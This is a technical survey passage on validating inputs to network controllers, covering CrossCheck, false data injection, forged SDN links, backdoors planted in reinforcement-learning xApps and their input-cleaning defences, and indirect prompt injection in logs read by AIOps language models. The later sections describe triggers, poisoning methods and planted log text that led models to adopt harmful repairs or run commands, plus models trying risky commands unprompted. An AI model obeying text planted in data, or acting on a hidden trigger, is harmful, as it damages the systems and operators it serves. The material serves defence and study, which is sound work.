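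Errors can also add capacity that the controller shouldn't use. *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a router that correctly reported itself as drained, meaning that it should carry no traffic. The topology service ignored part of this report and counted the router's links as available, which caused severe congestion. A topology that includes that router is reasonable on most days, so a check needs current information about the network to catch the error.

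### Measurements that should agree

CrossCheck collects seven signals for each link from a router X to a router Y. Four describe the link's status. Each router reports whether it detects a physical signal, such as light in the fibre, and whether it is exchanging regular "heartbeat" messages with its neighbour. Two are byte counters, one for what X sent and one for what Y received. The last is the load the link should carry, which CrossCheck calculates from the demand matrix and the routers' forwarding tables.

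In a working network, these signals must satisfy relations called invariants. Krentsel and colleagues measured how closely the invariants held over two weeks, using five-minute averages.

| Invariant | What should match | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| Link status | The two ends' reports of whether the link is up | 99.98% of reports |
| Link load | Bytes sent at one end and bytes received at the other | Within 4% for 95% of links |
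| Router load | Total traffic into a router and total traffic out of it | Within 0.21% for 95% of routers |
| Path load | Load calculated from demand and routes, and load on the counters | Within 5.6% for 75% of links, and within 15.3% for 95% |

These small mismatches arose without any fault, because packets are in transit when a counter is read, some packets get lost, and routers' clocks differ slightly. The path invariant is the loosest because routes may change partway through a measurement, and the calculation can then place traffic on a link the traffic has just left.

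In the 2024 paper, the team wrote the invariants by hand from their knowledge of how networks work, because they were concerned that learning from old records which measurements move together could produce false rules. If all the routers at a site were drained during the training period, all their counters would read zero, and a model might learn that they are always equal. It would then reject accurate readings once the site returned to service.

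The team also tried to keep CrossCheck's data separate from the software it checks. CrossCheck reads raw telemetry through a dedicated database, bypassing the aggregation programs that had caused several outages. Its repair and validation code is only about 350 lines of Python. The three classes of signal come from different parts of a router, and the team found no case in the five-year outage log in which two of them failed together.

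### Repairing the counters by voting

When a demand matrix doesn't match the counters, either could be wrong. CrossCheck therefore repairs the counter readings before checking the demand matrix, by comparing several estimates of each link's load. Otherwise, a router bug would make it reject good demand matrices.

The sending counter, the receiving counter and the demand calculation each give an estimate. The routers at the two ends provide two more, because what enters a router must also leave it. In an example from the paper, router X receives 100, 40 and 60 units of traffic on three links and sends 50 and 70 on two others. Its remaining link, to router Y, must therefore carry

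(100 + 40 + 60) − (50 + 70) = 80.

The same calculation at Y gives the fifth estimate. But each neighbouring link has three possible values of its own, so five neighbouring links allow 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations at X alone. CrossCheck samples them instead of trying them all:

1. For every link, pick one of its three direct estimates at random.
2. At every router, use these values to calculate what each of its links must carry.
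3. Do this 20 times and group results that are within 5% of each other. The largest group gives the router's estimate for a link, and its share of the 20 rounds gives the estimate's weight.
4. For each link, give the three direct estimates a weight of 1 each and add the two router estimates with their own weights. Group all five in the same way and find the heaviest group.
5. Accept the result for the one link with the heaviest group in the whole network. Keep that value fixed, and start again with the remaining links.

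If the counters at both ends of the example link wrongly read zero, the zeros have a combined weight of 2. If the demand calculation gives 81 and the two routers give 80 and 79 with weights of 0.9 and 0.8, the group around 80 has a weight of 2.7 and wins. If nearby faults reduced the routers' weights to 0.4 and 0.5, that group's weight would fall to 1.9 and the zeros would win.

Finalising the most certain link first helps in such cases. Each finalised value removes a source of error from the calculations at the link's two routers, so values from healthy parts of the network help correct those in a faulty area. Krentsel and colleagues prove that the method always repairs corrupted counters on a single link if the demand, the routes and the counters on other links are correct apart from ordinary noise. Their proof does not cover corruption on several links.

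### The tests for demand and topology

After the repair, CrossCheck compares each link's final load with the load calculated from demand. Even a healthy network has some mismatches, so CrossCheck rejects the demand matrix only if too many links have them.

The team calibrated the test's two settings on two weeks of trusted reference data. The tolerance for each link is 5.588%, the 75th percentile of the mismatches in that period. The cutoff for the whole network is 71.4%, just below the lowest share of agreeing links in any interval of that period.

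For example, CrossCheck rejects the matrix if 700 out of 1,000 links (70%) agree, but accepts it if 720 do. Because the tolerance is a 75th percentile, about 250 links disagree in an ordinary interval, and an error has to push about 36 more outside the tolerance to cause a rejection.

The calibration period must be clean because its worst interval sets the cutoff. If a brief unnoticed fault had reduced agreement to 60% once in those two weeks, the cutoff would be just below 60%. CrossCheck would then catch an error only if it affected about 150 more links than usual, instead of 36.

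The settings also don't transfer between networks. If each link independently has a 75% chance of agreeing, the share of agreeing links typically varies by about 1.4 percentage points in a network of 1,000 links, but by 5.9 points in one with 54. A cutoff of 71.4% would reject about a quarter of the good matrices in the smaller network. Krentsel and colleagues prove that, under this kind of independence assumption, both false rejections and missed errors fall exponentially as the number of links grows. One route change can affect a whole path, so real mismatches aren't fully independent, and the error rates may fall more slowly with size in actual networks.

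Checking the topology is simpler. CrossCheck combines a link's four status signals with a fifth, whether the repaired load is above zero, and treats the link as up if at least three of the five indicate that it is. If a bug makes X report a working link as down on both of its signals, Y's two signals and the traffic on the link still form a majority.

Setting up the system in a real network revealed two more sources of false rejections. Loads calculated from demand were consistently 2% below the counter readings, because some vendors' routers count packet headers, which the demand data leaves out. Some traffic also went from a data centre up to a router and back down without crossing the wide-area network, so counters recorded it but the demand matrix didn't. Both effects were harmless, but the team had to correct for them, as the 2% gap alone would have used up over a third of the tolerance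 on every link.

### Results from production and simulation

CrossCheck ran for four weeks on live data from Google's network as a "shadow" system, meaning its verdicts did not affect the controller. Other results come from replayed records or simulations.

| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production, live | Four weeks of demand and topology inputs | No false rejections; detected the one known wrong input |
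| Production, replayed | Topology data from a past outage | Detected that healthy links had been taken out of use |
| Simulation, Google's network | Removed 2–3% of total demand | 74% detected |
| Simulation, Google's network | Removed 5% of total demand or more | 100% detected |
| Simulation | Set up to 30% of counters to zero | No false rejections |
| Simulation | Deleted all forwarding entries on up to 4% of routers | No false rejections |
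| Simulation, GÉANT | Corrupted 30% of counters, or all counters on 30% of routers | Over 90% false rejections without repair; under 2% with it |

The fault in the live run affected a copy of the demand database. New code counted the traffic measured at end hosts twice, so all demands doubled for most of three days before engineers noticed. The fault caused no outage because the copy fed capacity planning but not the live controller. The share of links that CrossCheck found to agree dropped steeply as soon as the fault began, while the existing fixed checks did not detect it.

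This shows that the method works on real data, but doubling every demand is an easy error to detect, and one fault isn't enough to establish a detection rate. Zero false rejections in four weeks also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The run covered normal operation, so it didn't test the disasters that make fixed checks reject accurate data. CrossCheck should do better than fixed checks in a disaster, because a cut cable changes both the topology and the independent measurements. However, routes would also be changing quickly, which weakens the path invariant.

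The team simulated smaller errors using 2,000 snapshots from Google's network and 4,000 from each of two public data sets, Abilene and its European counterpart GÉANT. They calculated what the counters should show, added noise to reproduce the mismatches in real data, and then introduced errors. Detection was only slightly worse in Google's network when some demands rose while others fell, leaving the total about the same. It worsened more in Abilene, which has only 12 routers, because increases and decreases often cancelled out on shared links.

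In the GÉANT result, nearly every good demand matrix would fail without the repair because of bad counters. Most of the improvement came from counting the load calculated from demand as one of the votes on the true load. Although demand is the input CrossCheck is checking, it doesn't come from the routers, so it can break a tie when the counters at both ends of a link fail in the same way.

The repair can't always recover the topology. In another GÉANT simulation, every faulty router reported all its links as down and all its counters as zero. With more than a quarter of routers faulty, CrossCheck corrected about two thirds of the wrong link states. In the remaining cases, it would have accepted false reports that working links were down.

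A full check takes under 10 seconds, of which the repair takes about 9.1. That is fast enough for a controller that chooses new routes every few minutes, especially as the check can run while the controller is still calculating, but far too slow for the near-real-time RIC, where a decision may be due in 10 milliseconds. A mobile operator could still check the simpler invariants there, for example by comparing the total throughput that phones report with the traffic on the router behind their cell.

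### Errors that affect too few links

Krentsel and colleagues designed CrossCheck to catch bugs, and their simulated errors were random. An attacker can choose an error that affects very few links.

Suppose an attacker with access to the service that reports demand changes the entry for one pair of cities from 10 to 100 Gbps. In an example network in the CrossCheck paper, traffic for each pair takes four separate paths through about five routers each, so the false entry might affect around 20 links. If 750 of 1,000 links agreed before, at least 730 (73%) still agree, so CrossCheck accepts the matrix, however large the false entry is. The controller may then reserve capacity for traffic that doesn't exist and send other traffic on longer routes.

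The attacker doesn't need to change any counters, and the published simulations don't cover this case because they always altered at least 5% of the demand entries. That design is reasonable for the outages that prompted the work, in which errors affected large parts of the network.

An operator could add a test that rejects an individual entry if all the links on its paths disagree in the same direction. If mismatches were independent, 20 good links would all fail by chance about once in a trillion checks. But a real route change can cause mismatches along a whole path, so the test would sometimes reject a correct entry. It would also miss errors on busy links. The extra 90 Gbps adds 22.5 Gbps to each of four paths, which is within the 5.588% tolerance on any link that carries more than about 400 Gbps.

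The same dilution happens in a mobile network. If 50 phones in a cell average 4 Mbps each, the router behind the cell should carry about 200 Mbps. Lowering one phone's reported throughput from 20 to 12 Mbps reduces the reported total by 4%. A check with a 5% tolerance would accept the false report, and the resource-allocation xApp would give that phone four blocks it doesn't need.

Some false demands don't change any link's expected load. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, 100 units flow from A to D and another 100 from B to E. If the demand matrix instead lists 100 from A to E and 100 from B to D, every link counter still matches the expected load. This swap would go undetected at any tolerance, because link counters record only total traffic. Routers that counted traffic separately for each pair of endpoints could expose it.

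### False data that leaves the residual unchanged

An attacker who can also falsify counters has more options. Researchers first worked out the limits of this kind of check for electricity grids, where a control centre estimates the state of the grid from meters at many locations. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relation between the two as

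*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* the *n* unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and *e* the meters' ordinary errors. The matrix *H* follows from the layout of the grid and records how each quantity affects each meter. The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best,

*x̂* = (*H*<sup>T</sup>*WH*)<sup>−1</sup>*H*<sup>T</sup>*Wz*,

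where *W* gives more weight to more precise meters. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, and raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold.

Now suppose an attacker picks any error *c* and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. These are exactly the changes the meters would show if the state of the grid had really changed by *c*. Putting *z* + *Hc* into the formula gives a new estimate of *x̂* + *c*, so the new residual is

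(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The residual is the same as before the attack, so a stricter threshold can't detect the change without also rejecting the original readings. The residual test on its own therefore sets no limit on the error *c* that an attacker can introduce, whereas CUSUM limits how far an attacker can shift a steady reading without triggering an alarm.

In a communication network, *x* can stand for the sizes of traffic flows, and *H* for the routes that determine which counters record each flow. For example, a single flow of 60 Gbps passes through routers A, B, C and D. It crosses three links with a counter at each end, which gives six readings, and the end hosts' report of the demand gives a seventh. All seven readings should be 60, so *H* is a column of seven ones. The table shows what happens if an attacker tries to make the controller estimate the flow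 at 90 Gbps, assuming no noise and equal weights.

| Readings | Demand report | Six link counters | Estimate | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Only the demand report is false | 90 | 60 | 64.3 | 25.7 |
| All seven are false | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| All are false except one counter | 90 | Five at 90, one at 60 | 85.7 | 25.7 |

To leave no residual, the attacker must change all seven readings, which requires breaking into five separate systems: the demand service and all four routers. The attacker must also change the counters where the flow enters at A and leaves at D, but those are on routers the attacker would already control.

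In the last row, one accurate counter is enough to trigger the alarm, but that counter now has the largest residual. A common method for cleaning grid data removes the reading with the largest residual and repeats the check. Here, it would remove the only true reading and accept the false ones. The operator therefore needs to know in advance which counters are hardest to tamper with, and to investigate when their readings conflict with the rest instead of accepting the majority of readings.

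CrossCheck's voting has a similar weakness. An attacker who falsifies the demand figure and the counters at both ends of a link between two routers wins the vote on that link, because those three sources have a combined weight of 3 and the two router estimates add up to at most 2. In the vote on topology, a compromised router controls two of the five signals directly. It can gain a third signal by ignoring its neighbour's heartbeats, which makes the honest neighbour also report the link as down.

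Extra measurements add less protection if many of them pass through the same system. CrossCheck collects all its signals in a central database, so an attacker who could write to it could change all seven readings at once without breaking into any router. Similarly, a malicious xApp could change multiple measurements at once if it can overwrite records in the near-real-time RIC's shared database.

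Attackers may also need fewer readings than the size of the network suggests. In the journal version of the same paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that a hidden attack always exists for someone who controls more than *m* − *n* meters. In the example above, *m* − *n* = 7 − 1 = 6, so seven readings are always enough. On a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, they could usually set one chosen quantity to a false value by changing only ten readings. Most quantities affect just a few nearby meters, so the attacker can ignore the others. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) uses the structure of *H* in the same way to find attacks that need the fewest meters.

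The equivalent weak point in a communication network is a flow between neighbouring routers. It crosses one link, so an attacker needs to compromise only the demand service and two routers. An operator could count how many separate systems would have to report matching false data for each flow, and add independent measurements where the count is lowest.

These attacks are difficult to carry out. The attacker has to know *H*, which changes whenever engineers take equipment out of service, and must alter all the chosen meters at once. Liu and colleagues tested the attacks only in simulation, and their proof relies on a simplified, linear model of a grid. They add that experienced staff might notice odd results. Later work weakens some of these objections. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) studies attackers who try to learn enough about *H* from the measurements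 they can read. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that residual tests can also miss consistent false data in the more realistic non-linear model. In a network, anyone who can read the forwarding tables already knows the routes.

### Forged links

In many software-defined networks, the controller maps the topology using discovery packets instead of a stored plan. It tells switch A to send a discovery packet out of one port. The neighbouring switch, B, returns the packet to the controller, which records a link between A and B. If an attacker makes B pass the packet on to switch C, and C returns it, the controller records a link between A and C that doesn't exist.

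In *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization*, Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2026) examined five open-source controllers and ten discovery protocols. All were vulnerable to at least one of four attacks: forging a discovery packet, replaying an old one, relaying a current one to the wrong switch, or adding a forwarding rule that diverts discovery packets. *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (2024) describes the forwarding-rule attack. Signing the packets doesn't prevent relaying, as *sOFTDP* (2017) also notes, because the relayed packet is genuine and unchanged.

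Byte counters can expose some forged links. If A sends 40 Gbps into a supposed link to C and C receives only 15 Gbps from it, the two can't be directly connected. According to Chen and colleagues, existing systems that check links against other observations can detect forged, replayed and relayed packets, but they scale poorly and miss attacks that use forwarding rules. An operator whose cables rarely move can also compare every discovered link with a plan of the network, though a new link couldn't be used until someone had updated the plan.

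Chen and colleagues propose ChameleonDisc, a system that makes discovery packets hard to recognise. It sends decoys in the standard format, packets with randomised contents whose origin only the controller knows, and packets that resemble ordinary traffic. If a switch diverts only the decoys, the other packets contradict them by revealing the real link. Diverting everything that resembles ordinary traffic disrupts the network and draws attention to the switch. The controller changes its topology only after several consistent results in a row.

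In a test network with 252 links, ChameleonDisc took a median of 4.06 seconds to detect a malicious relay and increased average processor use by 13 percentage points. It took 1.37 to 4.53 seconds to accept a legitimate change, depending on the type. During that time, the controller may leave a repaired link unused or keep sending traffic to one that has failed. The design also assumes that the lead controller is trustworthy, and it covers attacks on ordinary traffic only if they aim to mislead discovery. A compromised switch that relayed every packet between A and C unchanged would probably pass, because the link would work as reported, but the attacker could read or delay all its traffic.

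## Removing hidden triggers and instructions from live inputs

An operator that buys a finished xApp never sees the model's training data, so it can't filter that data. If the vendor delivers a sealed program, the operator can't inspect or retrain the model either. The only data defence left against a backdoor is to clean the model's live inputs so that the trigger never reaches it intact. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing market for such xApps to the cost of training a good controller by reinforcement learning, which is more than many operators can afford.

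### How a backdoor gets into a reinforcement-learning xApp

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning model by adding a trigger to some training observations and attaching a false reward to the harmful action. The rewards for all other observations stay accurate, so the model learns to do its job well except when the trigger is present. Several published versions of this attack differ in when they interfere with training.

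| Attack | When it interferes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | During interaction with the network | Adds the trigger and a fixed bonus or penalty at every step of chosen episodes |
| BadRL | During interaction with the network | Adds the trigger and a false reward only at steps where the choice of action matters most |
| SleeperNets | After an episode ends | Rewrites the stored rewards, using knowledge of how the whole episode went |
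| Q-Incept | In the replay buffer | Adds invented records in which the harmful action follows the trigger and earns a good reward |

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces the Q-Incept attack. Recalculating rewards from raw counters could expose some of its changes to the training data, but only the vendor has the training records.

Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, tested TrojDRL and SleeperNets on an xApp that divides a base station's 50 resource blocks among three network slices. They trained the xApp on 73 hours of telemetry from Colosseum, a large emulator in which real radios communicate through simulated channels. The xApp could choose among 21 ways of dividing the blocks, and the backdoor was meant to make it give the mobile broadband slice only three blocks.

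The success of SleeperNets depended heavily on how much data it poisoned. When the team poisoned 1% or 10% of the observations, the trigger worked 90% to 92% of the time. At 0.5% it worked about 3% of the time, and at 25% less than 2%. One explanation the team offers for the drop at 25% is that the false rewards made the model choose the harmful action all the time, with or without the trigger. Such a model would fail ordinary acceptance tests. TrojDRL's success rate never reached 1%, but Uddin and colleagues later found that it worked every time on a simpler xApp with two actions.

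Lacava and colleagues also compared two triggers. One set the buffer level, throughput and packet count to −1, −2 and −3, which any range check would reject. The other set the number of connected phones to 19 and the power headroom (the power a phone has left for sending) to 15. Both values are within normal ranges, and this trigger worked just as well, so an attacker can avoid impossible values without making the trigger less effective.

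Yet neither a phone count of 19 nor a headroom of 15 occurred in the original data. The phone counts ran from 1 to 20 but skipped 19, and the headroom was always 0 or 31. A filter that compared readings with a list of previously observed values would have caught both. Rejecting the headroom value might be reasonable if the equipment reports only two levels, but rejecting the phone count would be a mistake because a cell will eventually serve 19 phones.

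The team then ran a poisoned xApp on a live near-real-time RIC in Colosseum, with one phone downloading data. The trigger usually cut the phone's slice from about 30 blocks to three, and the phone's throughput fell by 87% on average. Throughput sometimes recovered briefly because the trigger failed about 9% of the time. The test shows that the backdoor works in a running control loop, but with only one phone, it doesn't show how much harm the backdoor would do across a busy network.

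### Keeping only the normal part of each input

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to use a backdoored model safely without retraining it. Like the spectral filters for stored data, their method finds the main patterns in the measurements, but it keeps every input and removes only the part that doesn't fit:

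1. Run the model in a trusted setting, such as an isolated test cell, and record what it reads.
2. Subtract the average input, μ, from each recorded input.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the inputs vary most. Keep the strongest *d* of them as the columns of a matrix *B*. Together they span the "safe subspace".
4. Replace each live input *x* with μ + *BB*<sup>T</sup>(*x* − μ), which keeps only the part of its deviation from the average that lies in the safe subspace.
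5. Pass the result to the model, and raise an alarm if the removed part is unusually large.

Suppose an xApp reads two measurements, a cell's throughput and its block use, scaled so that they are always equal in clean data. All clean readings then lie along the direction (1, 1), and projecting a reading onto this direction replaces both numbers with their average. The table shows the effect of projection when an attacker adds each of three triggers to a clean reading of (5, 5).

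| Trigger | Reading with the trigger | After projection | What remains of the trigger | Off-subspace fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | (8, 2) | (5, 5) | Nothing | 1 |
| (3, 3) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) | All of it | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (8, 6) | (7, 7) | (2, 2) | 0.45 |

The off-subspace fraction is the length of the removed part divided by the length of the whole trigger. For the trigger (3, 1), projection removes (1, −1), so the fraction is √2/√10, or about 0.45. The remaining part, (2, 2), still has 89% of the original length, because the two parts are at right angles and so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the trigger. A trigger has to lie almost entirely outside the safe subspace before projection weakens it much.

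Projection never rejects a reading, but it can damage good data. Interference might make a cell use more blocks to deliver less throughput, giving a true reading of (3, 7). Projection turns this into (5, 5), so the xApp receives an ordinary reading just when it should react. Keeping more directions would preserve more of these true deviations but also let through more triggers. The clean recordings, like any trusted reference set, should include congestion and poor radio conditions, which an isolated test cell may not produce.

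Bharti and colleagues proved a limit on how much performance a model can lose when it reads projected inputs during an attack. In the form that Uddin and colleagues use, it is

loss ≤ *L*/(1 − γ)<sup>2</sup> × √(variance outside the safe subspace) + estimation error.

*L* measures how sharply the model's output can change when its input changes, and γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. The limit is very loose for typical settings. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)<sup>2</sup> is 10,000, but a controller that earns at most 1 per step can't have a total discounted reward above 100. The first term is below 100 only if *L* times the square root is under 0.01. The formula still shows that projection is safest when clean data varies in few directions and the model responds smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular xApp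 is safe.

### A test on recorded mobile telemetry

The 2022 paper tested projection on two Atari games. Uddin and colleagues applied it to O-RAN in a July 2026 preprint, using recorded telemetry from Colosseum. Each input contained eight measurements, including throughput, error rates and signal strength, over 20 time steps, for a total of 160 numbers. They estimated the safe subspace from 2,048 clean inputs and kept 20 directions. The xApp could either maintain service or degrade it. The team planted a backdoor with each of the four attacks in turn.

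Recovery was measured as the share of the lost reward that cleaning restored. In one case, the xApp's average return was 0.170 without an attack, −4.646 with the trigger and 0.167 after projection, a recovery of over 99.9%.

In the main test, recovery rounded to 100% for all four attacks. The part removed by projection was also larger for a triggered input than for a clean one at least 98% of the time. But the team had built these triggers by taking a distortion of the telemetry and deleting the part of it inside the safe subspace, so projection was bound to remove them, apart from errors in estimating the subspace.

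A harder test used the whole distortion, which lowered throughput, raised error rates and made the transmission settings look more cautious. Much of this distortion overlapped with normal variation. The table also shows results for an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and rebuilds it.

| Attack | Off-subspace fraction | Share of the trigger's length that remains | Recovery with projection | Recovery with the autoencoder |
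|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | About 93% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | About 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | About 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| BadRL | 98.5% | About 17% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The third column follows from the second by the same right-angle rule as in the example. The third column helps explain why removing two thirds of the SleeperNets trigger helped so little. That result is uncertain, because another comparison in the preprint gives a 7.5% recovery for SleeperNets under what appear to be the same conditions.

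The fraction depends on the trigger, not on how the attacker trained the backdoor. BadRL was a weak attack here because its trigger changed only a small part of the input, in a way that clean telemetry rarely does. The same training method with a different trigger could give a different result.

Besides the cleaning failing, the size of the removed part was also a poor alarm. For TrojDRL, Q-Incept and SleeperNets, it ranked triggered inputs above clean ones only 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Inputs with the TrojDRL trigger tended to have a smaller removed part than clean ones, so they looked more normal. A small neural network that used calculated features, including ratios between measurements, separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly, but it was trained on labelled examples of the triggers, which an operator would not have for an unknown backdoor.

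### What an autoencoder can add

Uddin and colleagues trained their autoencoder on clean inputs only. It compresses the 160 numbers to 24 and rebuilds the input from those, so it learns to produce inputs like those it was trained on. Unlike projection, it isn't limited to straight lines and flat surfaces. If clean readings lie between (1, 1) and (6, 6), projection accepts (8, 8) because it is on the same line, while an autoencoder might rebuild it as something close to (6, 6). A projection that keeps the direction of power headroom accepts every value between 0 and 31, whereas an autoencoder could learn that only the two ends of that range occur. Nobody has tested either method on the trigger that Lacava and colleagues hid in the headroom.

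The autoencoder can also alter accurate readings. On the busiest day of the year, a reading of (8, 8) might be correct, but the xApp would receive (6, 6) instead. The distortion in the harder test, with low throughput and many errors, resembles what a phone reports when its signal really is poor. An autoencoder that reliably turns such inputs back into normal ones may also hide real radio problems.

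The tests couldn't measure this drawback, because maintaining service was always the right action. A filter that replaced every input with the same ordinary one would presumably also have scored 100%. This may be why recovery in the main test stayed at 100% when the team used only eight clean samples to find the safe subspace. A controller that chooses among 21 allocations needs much more of the information in its input, and cleaning could make its choices worse even without an attack. Before deployment, an operator should run the xApp on unpoisoned inputs, including some recorded during congestion and failures, and compare its decisions with and without cleaning.

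Calibration also needs clean data. When triggered inputs made up 10% of the calibration data, projection's recovery against the overlapping BadRL trigger dropped from 99.9% to 0%. The trigger had become one of the main directions of variation, as happens when an attacker gradually poisons principal components. With Q-Incept, contamination raised recovery from 0% to 33%, and the preprint doesn't explain why.

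The projection step should be fast enough for the near-real-time RIC, because with 160 numbers and 20 directions it needs about 6,400 multiplications per input. But Uddin and colleagues didn't run the xApp on a live controller or test it against an attacker who adapted to the autoencoder. An attacker with a copy of the autoencoder could search for a trigger that it rebuilds almost unchanged.

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) and *PolicyGuard* (2026) are also meant to stop backdoors while a reinforcement-learning model is running. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) works on the model's internal signals instead of its inputs, so it wouldn't suit an xApp whose internals the vendor has sealed.

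### When telemetry contains instructions

Some operators also use language models to read logs and alarms, find the cause of a fault and suggest or carry out a repair. The industry calls this AIOps (AI for IT operations). Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) mentions Cisco among the companies that have deployed such tools, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) covers their use in running networks.

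An attacker can manipulate a language model without planting a backdoor, because the model already follows instructions in ordinary language. It may treat a sentence in a log as an instruction or as trustworthy advice. Planting such text for the model to read is called indirect prompt injection. Outsiders can often put text into logs without breaking into anything. For example, if someone tries to log in with an unknown username, the system may record whatever they typed as the username.

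Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed how planted text could make a repair tool harm the system it maintains. Their attacker sends faulty requests to a public website. The resulting error messages contain a false explanation of the fault and a harmful repair, such as going back to an older software version with a known security hole. The errors also set off an alarm, which prompts the tool's language model to investigate and read the planted text.

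In the 2026 USENIX Security version of the study, Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three test applications. The model adopted the attacker's repair in about 90% of them (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the more capable GPT-4.1). None of the attacks succeeded when the planted text instead used standard prompt-injection phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. A false diagnosis seems to work better because diagnosis is the model's task.

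Later tests found large differences between models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) placed harmful commands in cloud logs and gave eight models tools that appeared to run commands but only recorded them. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still tried to run some other risky command in 19.4% of trials. These figures come from a single author's preprint with hand-written attacks, and newer models may behave differently.

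Shah also tested commercial and open-source prompt-injection filters. None of the filters that could scan the logs caught more than one of the 32 attacks, although they flagged the same text outside a log. The timestamps and error codes around the planted text evidently made it look like routine technical content.

### Typed fields and removal of free text

One defence is to label each part of a log and tell the model that the contents are data, not instructions. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small model, which had to classify security logs, summarise them or recommend a response. Along with the labels, they removed suspicious phrases and restricted the model to a few fixed answers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

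| Defence | Average over all attacks and tasks | False claim of authority, when classifying logs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% |
| Labelled fields | 17.3% | 15% |
| Labelled fields and removal of suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22% |
| Labelled fields and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% |

The last column covers text disguised as an administrator's note calling the event harmless. Adding fixed answers to the labels made this attack more successful, even though it lowered the average success rate. Restricting the answers can't help if the note has already swayed the model's verdict, because "harmless" is one of the permitted answers. Summaries were the most vulnerable task. Text that imitated the end of a log entry and then added a false verdict succeeded in 96% of summaries without a defence and 38% with fixed answers.

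All these defences leave at least some of the attacker's text in the model's input. Typed fields can keep it out altogether. A program gives each field a type, such as a number within a range, a time or one of a fixed list of alarm codes, and rejects values that don't fit. A field that only accepts numbers from 0 to 100, for example, can't contain a sentence. Most radio telemetry is already numerical, so this would discard little good data.

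Usernames, web addresses and error messages do need free text. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called AIOpsShield that removes it in two stages:

1. Before deployment, the tool sends test requests containing a unique marker word to every public entry point it can find. It then searches the logs, metrics and request records for the marker, which shows which fields an outsider can fill. A language model writes templates for recognising these fields, and engineers should check them.
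2. During operation, the tool replaces the contents of these fields with neutral labels such as "User#12" before the repair model reads them. The same text always gets the same label.

If one account causes 500 failed logins, the repair model still receives 500 failures by User#12, but not the original username. It might therefore miss a fault that depends on the replaced text, such as a misspelled server name. Pasquini and colleagues report that the replacement had no practical effect on how well the model solved the faults in their benchmark. Engineers can still read the original logs.

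With the tool in place, none of the earlier attacks succeeded. But the attacker in those tests had no special access and did not adapt to the defence. The tool can miss an entry point during setup, or a message too irregular for a template. It also treats every field that an outsider can't fill as trusted. In a mobile network, a compromised base station or malicious xApp could also write text into those fields, so an operator would have to apply types or labels to everything from equipment or software it doesn't fully trust.

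Even after planted text is removed, false numbers can still mislead the model, and the model can still make bad decisions on its own. On harmless logs, Shah found that Llama 3.3 70B tried to run risky commands in 44% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Telling the models to only investigate and report reduced this to zero. On logs with planted commands, the same instruction cut attempts to run them to below 2% of trials for seven of the eight models, but Llama still tried in 30%. Read-only tools are more dependable than an instruction because they prevent the model from changing the network, whatever it reads.

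## Choosing how strict a filter should be

Most filters give each item a score, such as a residual or a distance from normal, and reject items whose scores exceed a threshold that the operator has to choose. A stricter threshold stops more corrupted data but leaves the controller with less good data.

### Moving one threshold

Suppose good readings have residuals that follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Corruption adds 3 to a reading, which moves the same curve to a centre of 3. The two curves overlap, so a residual of 2 could come from either. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the error rates for a filter that rejects any residual further than γ from zero:

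false rejection rate = 2*Q*(γ/σ)

detection rate = *Q*((γ − μ)/σ) + *Q*((γ + μ)/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation, μ is the shift that corruption causes, and *Q*(*x*) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies more than *x* standard deviations above its mean.

| Threshold γ | False rejection rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 50.0% |
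| 4 | 0.006% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold rejects less good data but misses more corruption, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires better information, such as several readings instead of one. If the corruption lasts and the readings vary independently, averaging four of them halves the standard deviation. A threshold of 1.5 on the average then rejects 0.27% of good data and detects 99.9% of the corruption, but the filter has to wait for four readings.

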